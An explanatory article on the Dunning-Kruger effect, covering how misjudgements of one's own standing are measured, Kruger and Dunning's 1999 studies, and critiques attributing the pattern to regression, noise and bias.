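# The Skilled-and-Unaware Account of Overconfidence: Why People Misjudge How They Compare with Others

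## How errors of self-assessment are measured

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the pattern that, on many tests of knowledge and reasoning, the lowest scorers greatly overestimate how they compare with others, while the highest scorers somewhat underestimate it. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning described the pattern in 1999, and critics of their explanation have found it in their own data too. The dispute is about whether the pattern arises because poor performers judge themselves less accurately than other people do, or whether everyone judges about equally badly.

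Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that poor performers are worse at judging their own performance. They reasoned that writing a grammatical sentence and spotting an ungrammatical one require the same knowledge, so someone who lacks it makes mistakes and also fails to notice them, which they called a dual burden. Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman replied in 2006 that people at every level of skill make similar random errors when they guess their standing, and share a bias that depends on how hard the task seems. Low scorers therefore look unaware when a task seems easy, because nearly everyone guesses high, and high scorers look unaware when it seems hard, because nearly everyone guesses low.

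Burson, Larrick and Klayman called their paper *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It*, so the short names for the two positions, "unskilled and unaware" and "skilled and unaware", differ only by a prefix. Clearer names are the unskilled-unaware hypothesis, or dual-burden account, for Kruger and Dunning's explanation, and the noise-plus-bias model for that of Burson and her colleagues.

Some writers use "Dunning-Kruger effect" to mean the finding, and others use it to mean Kruger and Dunning's explanation. In an interview with Nautilus, *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning said that many people use the name only for the fact that those at the bottom don't know they are there, whereas for him it also covers the mechanism. "Dunning-Kruger pattern" is a less ambiguous name for the finding alone that the lowest scorers overestimate themselves most and the highest scorers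 slightly underestimate themselves. Dunning pointed out in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022) that the misjudgements remain whichever explanation is right.

### The usual experiment

Most studies follow the same plan as Kruger and Dunning's study of logical reasoning, in which 45 Cornell undergraduates answered 20 questions from a preparation guide for the American law school admissions test. Before learning their scores, the students estimated how their general logical reasoning ability compared with that of their classmates, how their test score compared with their classmates' scores, and how many questions they had answered correctly. The order of these three estimates varied from person to person, in case one answer influenced the next.

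Kruger and Dunning had participants make the two comparisons by estimating their percentile, the percentage of peers they had outperformed. They explained that 0 meant the very bottom, 50 exactly average and 99 the very top. They then marked the tests, ranked the participants and compared each person's estimated percentile with the actual one. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) defines relative estimation error as a person's estimated percentile minus their actual percentile, and absolute estimation error as their estimated score minus their actual score. A positive error means the person guessed too high.

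Some researchers ask people to estimate their performance before the test as well as after it, as Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths did in a large replication in 2021. One of their questions, which *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) reprints, asked people how well they expected to do compared with the other participants in the study. Estimates made before the test can rest only on what people already believe about themselves, while later ones can also draw on their experience of answering the questions.

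The measured error also depends on the comparison group. In their study of humour, Kruger and Dunning asked students to compare themselves with the average Cornell student, but calculated the actual percentiles from the 65 participants, all recruited from psychology courses. If those 65 were unusual, a student who correctly judged their standing in the whole university could still be counted as mistaken. Estimates of general ability are also hard to check against a single test, which measures something narrower. Someone who reasons well but does badly that day will seem to overrate their ability if that score is the only measure.

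### Reading a quartile plot

Researchers usually present the results as a quartile plot, a graph of the average estimated and actual percentile for each quarter of the participants. In an invented class of 100 students who all get different scores on a test, the bottom quarter is the 25 lowest scorers. The lowest scorer outperformed nobody, the next outperformed one person, and so on up to the 25th, who outperformed 24, so the group's average actual percentile is about 12. The same counting gives about 37, 62 and 87 for the other three groups. The plot shows these averages alongside the average of the students' own percentile estimates in each group.

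| Quarter of the class | Average actual percentile | Average percentile estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12 | 55 | +43 |
| Second from bottom | 37 | 61 | +24 |
| Second from top | 62 | 67 | +5 |
| Top | 87 | 73 | −14 |

The plot has the four quarters on the horizontal axis and percentiles on the vertical axis, with one line for actual standing and one for estimated standing. The actual line carries almost no information, because ranking any class on any test produces nearly the same line, so the bottom quarter in each of Kruger and Dunning's four studies averaged between the 10th and 13th percentiles.

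Only the line of estimates is informative. Its height shows the bias of the class as a whole. These students put themselves at the 64th percentile on average, when the true average has to be about 50. Its slope shows how much they know about their standing. The line would be flat if they knew nothing and would match the line of actual standing if they knew it perfectly. The estimates rise by 18 points from the bottom quarter to the top, while actual standing rises by 75, so the students have only a weak idea of where they stand.

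The gaps between the lines depend on the height of the estimate line as well as its slope. In this plot, the bottom quarter's error is about three times as large as the top quarter's. If every estimate were 15 points lower, the bottom quarter's estimates would be 28 points too high and the top quarter's 29 points too low, even though the students could tell good performances from bad ones exactly as well as before. A large gap at the bottom of the plot is therefore weak evidence by itself that poor performers have less insight than others.

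The averages also hide how much individual guesses varied. The bottom quarter's average of 55 could come from students who all guessed near 55, or from about half guessing 25 and the rest 85. The ends of the scale limit errors in one direction, since a student at the 3rd percentile has almost no room to guess too low. Kruger and Dunning acknowledged this, and said the question was how large the overestimates were.

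Another difficulty is that researchers use the same test score both to sort students into quarters and to check the accuracy of their guesses. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, call this double-dipping and warn that it exposes the analysis to regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. Their example is the height and weight of 100 people. The 25 shortest will not all be among the 25 lightest, so as a group they rank higher for weight than for height, and the imperfect correlation is enough to explain this. Estimated and actual standing are also imperfectly correlated, which produces some of the gap at each end of a quartile plot.

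The same kind of graph can show raw scores. In the exam study *Unskilled and unaware*, whose title resembles Kruger and Dunning's, the bottom quarter of students scored 46.8 on average and estimated 71.0. With raw scores, the line for actual performance is informative because it depends on the test and on how widely the students differ.

### Score and rank

Psychologists long used the word "overconfidence" both for errors about one's score and for errors about one's rank. Moore and Healy (2008) separated the two in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is believing that one's score is higher than it is. Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher among others than one does. Moore and Healy count a belief that one is better than others as overplacement only when the actual scores don't justify it. They also distinguished overprecision, which is being too sure that a belief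 is accurate. By their count, about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence had examined overestimation and only about 5% had examined overplacement.

A student can easily overestimate her score without overestimating her rank. Suppose Ana gets 8 out of 20 questions right on a hard test but believes she got 11, an overestimate of 3. Her classmates also found the test hard and averaged 7, and she outperformed 60% of them. But she thinks they averaged 13 and guesses that she outperformed only 40%, which is 20 percentage points too low.

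On an easier test she gets 16 right and estimates her score correctly. Her classmates also averaged 16, and she outperformed half of them, but she thinks they averaged 13 and that she outperformed 75%. She has overplaced herself by 25 percentage points without overestimating her score.

Ana's guess about her rank depends on her beliefs about her own work and about everybody else's. A bad percentile estimate does not show which belief was wrong, so Kruger and Dunning added the question about raw scores to their logic study. Participants overplaced themselves, putting their test performance at the 61st percentile on average, well above the true average of 50. But they barely overestimated their scores, guessing an average of 13.3 correct answers when the real figure was 12.9. The bottom quarter overestimated their scores as well as their rank, which Kruger and Dunning took as a sign that these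 students were mistaken about themselves and not only about their peers.

The better-than-average effect occurs when the average member of a group rates themselves above the group's average. Driving is the standard example. The reverse, the worse-than-average effect, appears on tasks such as juggling and riding a unicycle, where Moore and Healy report that people routinely rate themselves below the median. The wording of the question matters because, if a few people drive terribly, most drivers can be better than the mean, but most drivers cannot be better than the median driver. Both effects describe groups, so they don't show which members are wrong.

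Metacognition is the ability to judge the quality of one's own thinking or performance, for instance by knowing which of 20 answers are probably wrong. The unskilled-unaware hypothesis says that poor performers lack this ability, but the usual experiment measures it only roughly. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues note that a single accurate overall estimate cannot show whether a person had good insight or made a lucky guess. Asking for a confidence rating after each question gives researchers much more information, since they can check whether a person is more confident about right answers than about wrong ones.

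### Two popular misreadings

Kruger and Dunning tested humour, logic and grammar separately, and "the bottom quartile" meant only the people who had done worst on a given test. The same person could be in the bottom quarter for grammar and the top quarter for logic. In popular use, the Dunning-Kruger effect is often a claim about intelligence, which these studies do not address. For example, McIntosh and Della Sala mention a YouTube clip in which the comedian John Cleese explains that stupid people are too stupid to know they are stupid.

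Some researchers have since asked people to estimate their own intelligence and compared the estimates with their IQ scores. Dunning told Nautilus that he would not ask about an ability so broad, because "intelligence" means too many different things to different people. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real* (McGill University, 2021) quotes a message in which he wrote, "The effect is about us, not them," meaning that everyone is incompetent at something.

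In a quartile plot, the line of estimates normally slopes upward, as it does for the invented class. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni stressed in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn't* that incompetent people think they are much better than they are, but typically do not think they are quite as good as people who are good. Many people mistakenly believe that the worst performers think they are the best. A graph that circulates online encourages this belief by showing confidence rising to a peak called "Mt. Stupid" among people who know almost nothing, then falling sharply as they learn more. McIntosh and Della Sala point out that the graph is not based on real data.

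The evidence is fairly consistent that poor performers rate themselves lower than good performers do. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes 141 students who estimated their results on a course exam they had just taken. Those in the bottom quarter were actually around the 12th percentile but placed themselves near the 60th, which was still some 15 to 20 points below where the top quarter placed themselves. They also estimated their raw scores about 8 points lower, out of 45, than the top quarter did. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues found the same ordering with a finer measure, asking participants to rate their confidence after each of a series of visual reasoning puzzles. Those who performed poorly were less confident on average than those who performed well.

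Low and high performers sometimes give only slightly different estimates of their own performance. In Kruger and Dunning's logic study, the bottom quarter put their test performance at the 62nd percentile and the top quarter put theirs at the 68th, although the two groups were actually 74 percentile points apart.

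## The claim that lack of skill hides itself

The dual-burden account begins with Kruger and Dunning's claim that checking an answer usually takes the same knowledge as producing it. Dunning gives an example in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*. Many children asked for 33 − 17 answer 24 because they believe that subtraction means taking the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. They take 1 from 3 and 3 from 7. A child who checks the answer with the same rule will get 24 again, and may feel surer of it.

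The next step in the argument is that people normally choose the answer that seems best to them, so someone who cannot see their mistakes finds all their answers reasonable and concludes that the test went well. Kruger and Dunning opened their paper with McArthur Wheeler, who robbed two Pittsburgh banks in 1995 without a disguise. His plan depended on the false belief that lemon juice on his face would make it invisible to the cameras, and because he held that belief, he thought the plan was good.

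Checking an answer does not always take the same knowledge as producing it. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (2023), a review that accepts the explanation, describes the two kinds of knowledge as often the same "or at least similar", and gives the example of students factoring quadratic equations. A student who factors x² + 5x + 6 as (x + 1)(x + 6) can multiply the brackets out, get x² + 7x + 6, and see that her answer is wrong. Multiplying out is easier than factoring, so a student who is bad at factoring can still catch the error. She will miss it only if she also multiplies the brackets wrongly or doesn't check.

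### Where the explanation should apply

Kruger and Dunning limited this explanation to skills that consist mainly of knowledge, such as grammar and logic. A golfer may know which club to use and still hit a bad shot, but nobody needs a good swing to see where the ball went. Similarly, basketball coaches know that they can't dunk, although they understand the game very well.

Some evidence fits this limit. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Dunning cites a 1982 review by Mabe and West that compared people's ratings of their own skills with their actual performance. The correlation was about 0.47 for athletic skills, 0.17 for medical tasks and 0.04 for managerial skills, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Dunning also describes college football players who agreed with their coaches about their own strength, speed and size, but rated their mental toughness and "football sense"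 more highly than the coaches did. These differences could have other causes, though. Athletes get faster and clearer feedback than managers, and people agree more about what counts as running fast than about what counts as managing well.

The explanation also requires people to know enough about a subject to come up with answers that seem plausible to them. Most people realise that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. Kruger and Dunning wrote that people with no idea how to respond do not overestimate themselves, and if anything rate themselves below their peers. They had no data on how much knowledge is enough. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because if the worst performers on a very hard test rate themselves low, a defender can reply that those people knew too little for the explanation to apply.

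### The predictions and the four studies

Kruger and Dunning made four predictions about people who do badly on a test, compared with people who do well:

1. They overestimate their ability and performance much more.
2. They are worse at recognising good performance, whether their own or someone else's.
3. They learn less about their own standing from seeing other people's work.
4. They can come to see their shortcomings if someone first makes them more competent.

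Rival explanations also predict that the lowest scorers will greatly overestimate themselves. The other three predictions are about the ability to judge, so they test the skilled-and-unaware explanation more directly.

All four studies used Cornell undergraduates. In the study of humour, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were on a scale from 1 to 11. Kruger and Dunning had emailed the same jokes to professional comedians. Eight sent back ratings, and Kruger and Dunning dropped one who disagreed with the rest. Each student's score was the correlation between their ratings and those of the remaining seven comedians. This is the least convincing of the four tests, since a student who disagrees with the comedians may simply have a different sense of humour. Kruger and Dunning recognised the problem and chose topics with definite right answers for the other studies.

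In the logic study, 45 students answered 20 questions from a law school admissions guide. In the grammar study, 84 students read 20 sentences, each with an underlined part, and decided whether that part was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. In the last study, 140 students tried ten logic puzzles about cards. The table shows the averages for the bottom quarter in each study.

| Study | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile, general ability | Estimated percentile, test score | Correct answers | Estimated correct answers |
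|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (16 students) | 12 | 58 | not asked | not applicable | not asked |
| Logic (11) | 12 | 68 | 62 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar (17) | 10 | 67 | 61 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card puzzles (37) | 13 | 55 | 53 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

In the logic study, the bottom quarter thought they had answered 14.2 questions correctly. The top quarter thought they had answered 14.0, but they had actually answered 16.9. The groups are small, however, and the results vary. The lowest scorers on the card puzzles, for example, thought they were about average, not above it.

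Students also seem to have known more about their scores than about their rank. On the grammar test, estimated scores correlated with actual scores at 0.54 across the whole sample, but estimated rank correlated with actual scores at only 0.19.

Across the four studies, the bottom quarter overestimated their ability by an average of 50 percentile points, while the other students overestimated theirs by just over 6. Kruger and Dunning said their analysis could not explain the smaller error. They thought overestimation also had other causes, such as wanting to think well of oneself, remembering one's successes more readily than one's failures, and ignoring how capable other people are.

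They also found it puzzling that students who had spent years taking tests of this kind had not learned how good they were. One reason they suggested is that people seldom hear criticism of their abilities. Another is that a failure has many possible causes, so a student can blame a bad mark on bad luck or too little effort.

### Grading other people's tests

To find out whether poor performers are worse at judging work in general, Kruger and Dunning invited back the 17 grammar students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter four to six weeks after the test. All of them came, and each received five tests that other students had taken. The five tests had the same average and spread of scores as the whole group, and the researchers told the students so. The students then estimated how many questions each test-taker had answered correctly.

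The correlation between the grades a student gave and the true scores averaged 0.66 for the top students and 0.37 for the bottom students. Over the five tests, the bottom students' grades were off by a total of 17.4 questions, or about 3.5 per test, compared with 9.2, or a little under 2 per test, for the top students.

Vanity is an unlikely explanation for this difference, since the students were grading somebody else. But the result follows almost directly from the bottom students' poor grammar. The graders had no answer key, so they relied on their own idea of the right answers. A student who got 9 out of 20 questions right would be comparing the test with answers that were wrong more than half the time. She would grade badly even if her only problem were not knowing the rules of grammar.

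The graders then looked at their own tests again and gave new estimates of how they compared with their classmates. The top students raised their estimated rank on the test from about the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to their actual average of 89. The bottom students raised theirs from the 61st to the 65th, a change small enough to be due to chance. Kruger and Dunning concluded that only the top students had learned something from their classmates' work.

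This evidence is weaker than the grading results. Both groups raised their estimates of how they had ranked on the test. This made the top students more accurate, because they had started too low, and the bottom students less accurate, because they had started too high. Kruger and Dunning reported separate significance tests for the two groups, which do not establish that one group changed more than the other. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Dunning mentions a similar result among medical students. After watching videos of other students interviewing, the best interviewers raised their self-ratings closer to their supervisors' ratings, while the worst did not change theirs.

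### Why the best performers guess too low

The top scorers need a separate explanation, because they have the knowledge to judge their own work and still underestimate their rank. Kruger and Dunning attributed this to the false-consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think and act as they do. A student who finds a question easy assumes that most of her classmates also got it right, so she may know that she did well without realising that this was unusual.

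If that is correct, top scorers should be wrong about their rank but about right about their score. The grammar study fits this prediction well. The top quarter answered 16.4 questions correctly and thought they had answered 16.9, but they placed themselves at the 70th percentile when they were at the 89th. Grading their classmates' tests raised their estimates of their rank but did not change their estimates of their score. The explanation predicts this, because other people's mistakes are evidence about how others did, not about one's own answers.

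The logic study fits less well, because the top quarter underestimated their scores by almost three questions, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance in a group of 13. The card puzzles can't resolve the question, because everyone in the top quarter had a perfect score and any error had to be an underestimate. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Dunning later attributed top performers' errors to a mixture of mistakes about themselves and mistakes about their peers.

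### Ten minutes of logic training

The most important experiment used the card puzzles, which psychologists call Wason selection tasks. A typical puzzle shows four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, and gives the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it must have an odd number on the other. The task is to choose the cards one must turn over to test the rule.

The answer is A and 4. The A card breaks the rule if it has an even number on the back, and the 4 card breaks it if it has a vowel. The 7 card cannot break the rule, because the rule allows odd numbers with any letter. People who get the puzzle wrong typically choose A alone, or A and 7, the cards that match the wording of the rule.

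The 140 students solved ten of these puzzles and estimated their scores and their standing. Kruger and Dunning then chose half of them at random to spend about ten minutes on a training packet that explained how to test such rules. The other half spent the time on an unrelated task. Afterwards all the students marked each of their own answers as right or wrong and made their estimates again. Nobody changed any answers, so the training could affect only how the students judged a test they had already taken.

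Before the training, the 19 trained students in the bottom quarter thought they had solved 5.3 puzzles out of 10. Afterwards they thought they had solved 1.0, which was not significantly different from their actual score. Their estimates of their rank on the test fell from the 51st percentile to the 32nd, and those of their general reasoning ability fell from the 55th to the 44th. The 18 untrained students in the bottom quarter left their percentile estimates at about 55 and raised their estimated score from 5.8 to 6.3.

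The training had an equally large effect on how accurately the students marked their own work. In the bottom quarter, trained students correctly judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers, compared with only 3.5 for untrained students. Top scorers averaged 9.9.

Because students were randomly assigned to receive the packet, this is good evidence that the training caused the change. It also counts against the idea that poor performers secretly know how badly they have done and won't admit it, since these students readily lowered their estimates once they could see their mistakes. Kruger and Dunning also used the result to argue against regression to the mean as an explanation for the pattern, since regression gives no reason for anyone's estimate to change after a lesson. But the experiment shows only that better information improves estimates, not how much of the original gap came from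 regression.

After the training, the students had their scores about right but still placed themselves at the 32nd percentile, when the bottom quarter as a whole was at the 13th. A student who believes that she solved one puzzle out of ten and still did better than a third of the class must think that many of her classmates did terribly. Kruger and Dunning had concluded that poor performers are mistaken about themselves and top performers about other people, but these poor performers were apparently mistaken about other people too.

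### The mediation analysis

Kruger and Dunning also wanted to show that poor performers overestimated themselves because they could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They used mediation analysis, a statistical method for testing whether one thing (here, low skill) affects another (inflated self-estimates) through a third (poor judgement of one's own answers).

The method they followed requires three findings. Students with lower scores must give more inflated estimates and be worse at marking their own answers. Among students with the same score, those who mark their answers less accurately must still give more inflated estimates. All three held for the 70 untrained students. In a second analysis, of the bottom quarter only, they found that training no longer predicted the accuracy of the estimates once they accounted for marking accuracy. They concluded that the training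 had worked by improving the students' ability to judge their answers.

But marking accuracy and overestimation are almost the same measurement for these students. Suppose a student got all ten puzzles wrong and estimates her score by counting the answers she marked as right. The number of answers she judged correctly and the number of points by which she overestimates her score will always add up to ten. If she marked six answers as right, she judged four correctly and overestimates her score by six. If she marked only one as right, she judged nine correctly and overestimates her score by one.

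The averages match this arithmetic closely. The untrained students in the bottom quarter correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong for 3.5 puzzles, and thought that they had solved 6.3. For the trained students, the figures were 9.3 and 1.0. We would therefore expect one measure to predict the other, and we learn little about the cause of either from the fact that it did. The students made their first estimates before they marked their answers, so the link between those estimates and the marking is not pure arithmetic. But a student who thinks that she did well will probably give a high estimate and then mark most of her answers as right.

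Mediation analysis also has a more general weakness. Kruger and Dunning randomly assigned students to training, but they could not randomly assign how well students marked their answers. Learning the rule could have improved the marking and lowered the estimates without one causing the other. In a replication, *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), Krueger and Mueller found no evidence of mediation for any of the variables they tried.

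### A missing rule or a poorer ability to judge

Kruger and Dunning said that poor performers lack metacognitive skill, but their training experiment does not show what exactly they lack. Poor performers may judge their answers the same way everyone else does, but misjudge them because they have the wrong rule for solving the problem. Or they may also be worse at monitoring their own thinking, regardless of what they know. Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a common belief that fits this second possibility, that people with better memory and attention are also better at monitoring how well they are learning.

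The training experiment supports only the narrower claim. The same piece of logic solves all ten card puzzles, so a student who learns it can look back and see that she chose the wrong cards every time. An answer key would have shown her the same thing without improving her ability to monitor herself.

A later look at the same data points in this direction. Dunning reports in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* that he and a colleague, Williams, picked out the students who had applied one rule to all ten puzzles. The 28 who got every puzzle right thought on average that they had solved 8.9, and the 8 who got every puzzle wrong thought they had solved 8.3. Both groups seem to have taken their consistency as a sign that they were doing well, though it was a reliable sign only for the students whose rule was correct. The comparison is rough because the second group had only 8 students, and they did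 place themselves 13 percentile points lower on the test than the successful students did.

Williams and Dunning also tested the effect of consistency in an experiment. The cartoonist Al Hirschfeld hid his daughter's name, Nina, in his drawings, and participants searched for it while a computer uncovered each drawing one square at a time. Some participants saw the squares in the same order for every drawing, and others saw them in a different order each time. The two groups did equally well, but those who saw the regular order thought they had done better.

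Questions with a tempting wrong answer also lead people to greatly overestimate their scores. The best-known examples are in the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. According to *Dunning-Kruger effects in reasoning*, the people who made the most errors on this test overestimated their scores by a factor of more than three. The 2021 paper *Intuitive Errors Predict Overconfidence on the Cognitive Reflection Test* links the overestimates to tempting errors in particular.

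Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) proposed an explanation for such cases and supported it with seven studies. People who think a problem through are aware of both the right answer and the tempting one, and can see why the right one is better. This also helps them judge how others did. People who answer intuitively are aware of only the tempting answer, so they have nothing to compare it with.

This resembles Kruger and Dunning's explanation, except that almost any adult who answers "10 cents" knows enough arithmetic to find the mistake but doesn't check. People can therefore be unaware of an error even when they know enough to detect it.

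Skilled people can also fail to notice what they have missed. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* describes another experiment, in which Dunning and Deanna Caputo gave people three puzzles from Boggle, a game where players look for words in a grid of letters. On average, participants thought they had missed 18 words, but they had missed 154. Their guesses had no reliable relation to the true number. Once the researchers told them how many words they had missed, they did take this into account in rating themselves. This supports the idea that people can't see the gaps in their own knowledge, but it applies to participants in general and not especially to the worst players.

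People who can't see their mistakes could just as well assume they did badly, so their confidence needs further explanation. *Why People Fail to Recognize Their Own Incompetence* (2003), by Dunning, Kruger and two colleagues, suggests that people rely partly on their existing opinions of their abilities. Ehrlinger and Dunning tested this by giving students the same ten reasoning questions, labeled for some as a test of abstract reasoning, which the students thought they were good at, and for others as a test of computer programming skills. The first group placed themselves 12 percentile points higher than the second, although the two groups' actual scores were the same.

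A low scorer with a good opinion of her reasoning could therefore overestimate herself without being any worse than other people at monitoring her thinking. Confidence ratings for each answer can show whether she is worse, but only if researchers separate her general level of confidence from her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The 1999 studies did not separate them. The two can differ. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (2026) found that low scorers' confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right, but that it was also generally low.

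## How imperfect self-knowledge produces the pattern by itself

Low scorers can overestimate themselves far more than high scorers do even when both groups judge their own work equally well. This happens if people have only a rough idea of where they stand and most guess a little high. Critics made this argument within three years of Kruger and Dunning's paper, and Burson, Larrick and Klayman later built their noise-plus-bias model on it.

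### The arithmetic of regression

Suppose people's guesses about their standing correlate with their actual standing at 0.3. Suppose also that nobody is biased, so the guesses average out at the 50th percentile, and that the guesses are as spread out as the actual standings. If both follow a bell curve, someone at the 12th percentile is 1.18 standard deviations below average. (A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average.) With a correlation of 0.3, people at that level will typically guess that they are 0.3 times as far below average, or 0.35 standard deviations, which is about the 36th percentile. By the same calculation, people at the 88th percentile will typically guess the 64th.

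The pattern appears because researchers select the bottom group by score, so all its scores are low, while its guesses are a mixture of high and low that leans only slightly towards low. The lean is stronger when people know their standing better. If the correlation between guesses and scores is 0.5, people at the 12th percentile would typically guess the 28th, and with no correlation they would typically guess the 50th.

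Sorting people by their guesses reverses the result. In the same example, people who guess that they are at the 12th percentile are typically at the 36th, so the least confident people underestimate themselves. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2021), in *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, recommends checking predictions by plotting what happened against what people predicted. Kruger and Dunning's quartile plots instead show what people predicted against how they performed.

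Regression alone produces equally large errors in the bottom and top quarters. In real data, the bottom quarter's error is usually much larger, so the explanation must also include a general tendency to guess high. The table shows the example with 15 percentile points added to every guess.

| Actual percentile | Typical guess without bias | Error | Typical guess with bias | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
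| 12 | 36 | +24 | 51 | +39 |
| 88 | 64 | −24 | 79 | −9 |

The bias increases low scorers' errors and almost cancels high scorers' errors, even though everyone has the same bias and the same amount of self-knowledge. A bias of this size is realistic. McIntosh and Della Sala point out that the students in Kruger and Dunning's humour study placed themselves at about the 65th percentile on average.

The logic study offers a rough check, because the same students estimated both their rank and their score. On average, they placed themselves 11 percentile points too high, and their errors about rank were very lopsided, with the bottom quarter guessing 50 points too high and the top quarter 18 points too low. Their score estimates had hardly any bias on average, and the errors were much closer to symmetrical. According to an article on Social Science Space, the bottom quarter overestimated their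 scores by around 20 percentage points and the top quarter underestimated theirs by roughly 15.

The fit is not perfect. If estimates regress towards an average of 61, the bottom quarter should place themselves somewhat below 61, but they placed themselves at 62. With 11 students in the group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Krueger and Mueller's replication

In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, Joachim Krueger (not the Kruger of Kruger and Dunning) and Ross Mueller tested this simpler explanation. They repeated the usual experiment with an easy test and a difficult one, and found the same pattern of errors but not the mediation that Kruger and Dunning had reported.

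They then statistically removed each part of the regression explanation in turn. With the better-than-average effect removed, low scorers should overestimate themselves by as much as high scorers underestimate themselves. Removing regression instead should leave only the better-than-average effect, so everyone should overestimate by about the same amount. The lopsidedness disappeared in both cases, as predicted.

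Krueger and Mueller even found that high scorers were more likely than low scorers to ignore their own estimates of how others had done when judging their own rank. This is a mistake, because a student who thinks her classmates did very well should lower her estimate of her own rank. The finding is a problem for Kruger and Dunning's explanation of why the best performers guess too low, which is that they overestimate how well their classmates did. That belief can lower their estimated rank only if they take it into account.

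Kruger and Dunning replied in the same issue of the journal. They objected that Krueger and Mueller had used unreliable tests and poor measures of the mediating variables, and repeated that regression could not explain the effect of the logic training. They accepted that chance in test scores makes low scorers look worse than they are and adds to the pattern. But they wrote that unreliability "cannot fully explain this miscalibration" (quoted in Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*), and the pattern remained when they corrected their own data for it.

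Replication Index argues that this reply dealt with only half of Krueger and Mueller's criticism. They had made two points, one about chance in the scores and one about people's imperfect knowledge of how they did. Correcting for unreliable tests addresses only the first.

### Reliability and predictability

Burson, Larrick and Klayman distinguished the reliability of a test from its predictability. A test is reliable if it ranks people in the same order when they take it again. It is predictable if people can tell, from the information they have, how they did compared with others.

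They explained the difference with blindfolded coin-tossers. In one version of the example, people toss a coin 20 times and score a point for each head. This "test" has no reliability, since someone who gets 14 heads today is no more likely than anyone else to get 14 tomorrow. But a person who watches the coins land can count her score exactly. If she wears a blindfold, her best guess is always 10. She will overestimate her score by 4 if she got 6 heads and underestimate it by 4 if she got 14. A group of blindfolded tossers would produce a quartile plot in which the worst performers seem badly overconfident and the best seem modest.

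People can also misjudge their rank on a reliable test. A laboratory test for cholesterol ranks people fairly consistently, but most people could not say where they rank. If they guessed, those with the lowest levels would guess too high and those with the highest would guess too low, however accurate the test was.

Luck in a test score therefore matters only when people don't notice it. A student leaving an exam probably knows whether she revised the right topics, but not whether her guesses on the multiple-choice questions were correct, so she can allow for only the first kind of luck when she estimates her score. Before the exam she can allow for neither, so studies that ask for predictions should show more of this regression than studies that ask for estimates afterwards.

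### Sorting people with a second test

In the usual experiment, luck affects both how skilled a person looks and how far off their estimate seems. Suppose Ben normally gets 12 out of 20 questions right and always predicts 12. On a bad day he gets 9, so he looks like a weaker student who overestimates himself by 3. On a good day he gets 15 and looks like a stronger student who underestimates himself by 3, even though he knows himself equally well on both days.

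Researchers can remove this effect with a second test. They sort the students by their scores on one test and compare the students' self-estimates with their scores on the other. Students who landed in the bottom group through bad luck will, on average, have ordinary luck on the other test. If the bottom group still overestimates itself more than the top group, luck in the scores cannot be the reason.

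Krueger and Mueller used this method, as Burson and her colleagues later did with a word game, and the difference in overestimation between low and high scorers disappeared. But their tests were too noisy for this to be strong evidence. When people took the tests twice, their scores correlated at 0.56 on the easy test and only 0.17 on the difficult one. With a correlation of 0.17, students who score one standard deviation below average the first time score, on average, only about a sixth of a standard deviation below average the second time. The "low" and "high" groups then hardly differ in skill, so we would expect little difference in their overconfidence even if unskilled people were more overconfident.

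Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017) found a way around this problem in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*. In their model, a student's performance is skill plus luck, and overconfidence is the student's perceived skill minus their actual skill. Overestimation, the expected grade minus the actual one, therefore equals overconfidence minus luck. Bad luck lowers the grade and raises overestimation by the same amount.

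The model also shows how large the distortion can be. Let *b* be the true change in overconfidence for each additional point of skill. If researchers simply compare overestimation with performance, their result will on average differ from *b* by

−(1 + *b*) × (the share of the variation in scores that is due to luck).

If overconfidence has nothing to do with skill, *b* is 0. On a test where luck causes half of the variation in scores, overestimation will still seem to fall by half a point for each extra point scored. On a test as noisy as Krueger and Mueller's difficult test, it would seem to fall by about 0.83 points.

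Feld and colleagues applied the model to a second-year economics course at Maastricht University. Four weeks before the exam, students predicted their grades on a scale from 0 to 10, and those who came within 0.25 points could win a €20 voucher. The 67 students in the analysis expected 7.07 on average and got 6.45. None predicted a grade below the pass mark of 5.5, but at least a quarter got one.

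As their second measure of skill, the researchers used each student's average first-year grade, which typically combined eight courses. This average also contains some luck, so simply sorting students by it would have blurred the difference between strong and weak students, as in Krueger and Mueller's study. To correct for this, the researchers used the average as an instrumental variable. Students whose first-year average was one point higher got exam grades 0.86 points higher, and overestimated those grades by about 0.51 points less. Dividing −0.51 by 0.86 gives a change in overconfidence of −0.60 for each point of skill.

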